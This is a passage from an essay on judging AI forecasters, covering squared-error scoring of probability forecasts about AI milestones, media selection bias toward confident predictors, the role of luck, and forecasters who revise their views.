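Forecasts that state a probability can be scored. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his squared error was 0.36. On the sceptical side, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. The squared error will be about 0.0036 if Anthropic's forecast fails and about 0.88 if it comes true. One result can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, but a few dozen such forecasts could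 start to.

### Which forecasts people hear

Public attention distorts the sample further. Suppose 100 people forecast whether AI will pass a certain test next year. Ninety give probabilities between 30% and 70%, five say it certainly will and five say it certainly won't. Journalists find the ten certain people easier to quote, so the public will hear little from the 90 who were unsure. Whatever happens, five of the ten will look brilliant and five foolish. Readers who see only the people journalists chose may conclude that calibrated sceptics hardly exist.

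There is some evidence that this happens in other fields. Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades studying political forecasts, found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

Luck makes the effect stronger. If 64 people guess at random on six yes-or-no questions, on average one will get all six right. That person may become famous for foresight, and people will then pay attention to their seventh guess, which is no more likely to be right than anyone else's. Brooks and Kokotajlo clearly did more than guess. But we know about their old predictions partly because they turned out well, and similar lists of predictions that failed are easier to forget.

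Famous forecasters also don't always stay on one side. Barnett offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon, and later bet that AI would do well in Caplan's exams. Marcus complains that LeCun used to dismiss his criticisms of LLMs and later repeated them. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their own forecasts to later dates during 2025. Someone who changes sides in response to evidence may be better calibrated than someone who never does, but is harder to label as a sceptic or an optimist.

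These famous records therefore cannot show whether well-calibrated scepticism is rare. Few of the sceptics gave probabilities, and the records that are easiest to find belong to people whom journalists and readers had already singled out. Scored tournaments provide better evidence, because participants have to state probabilities and the organisers keep forecasts that would otherwise be forgotten.
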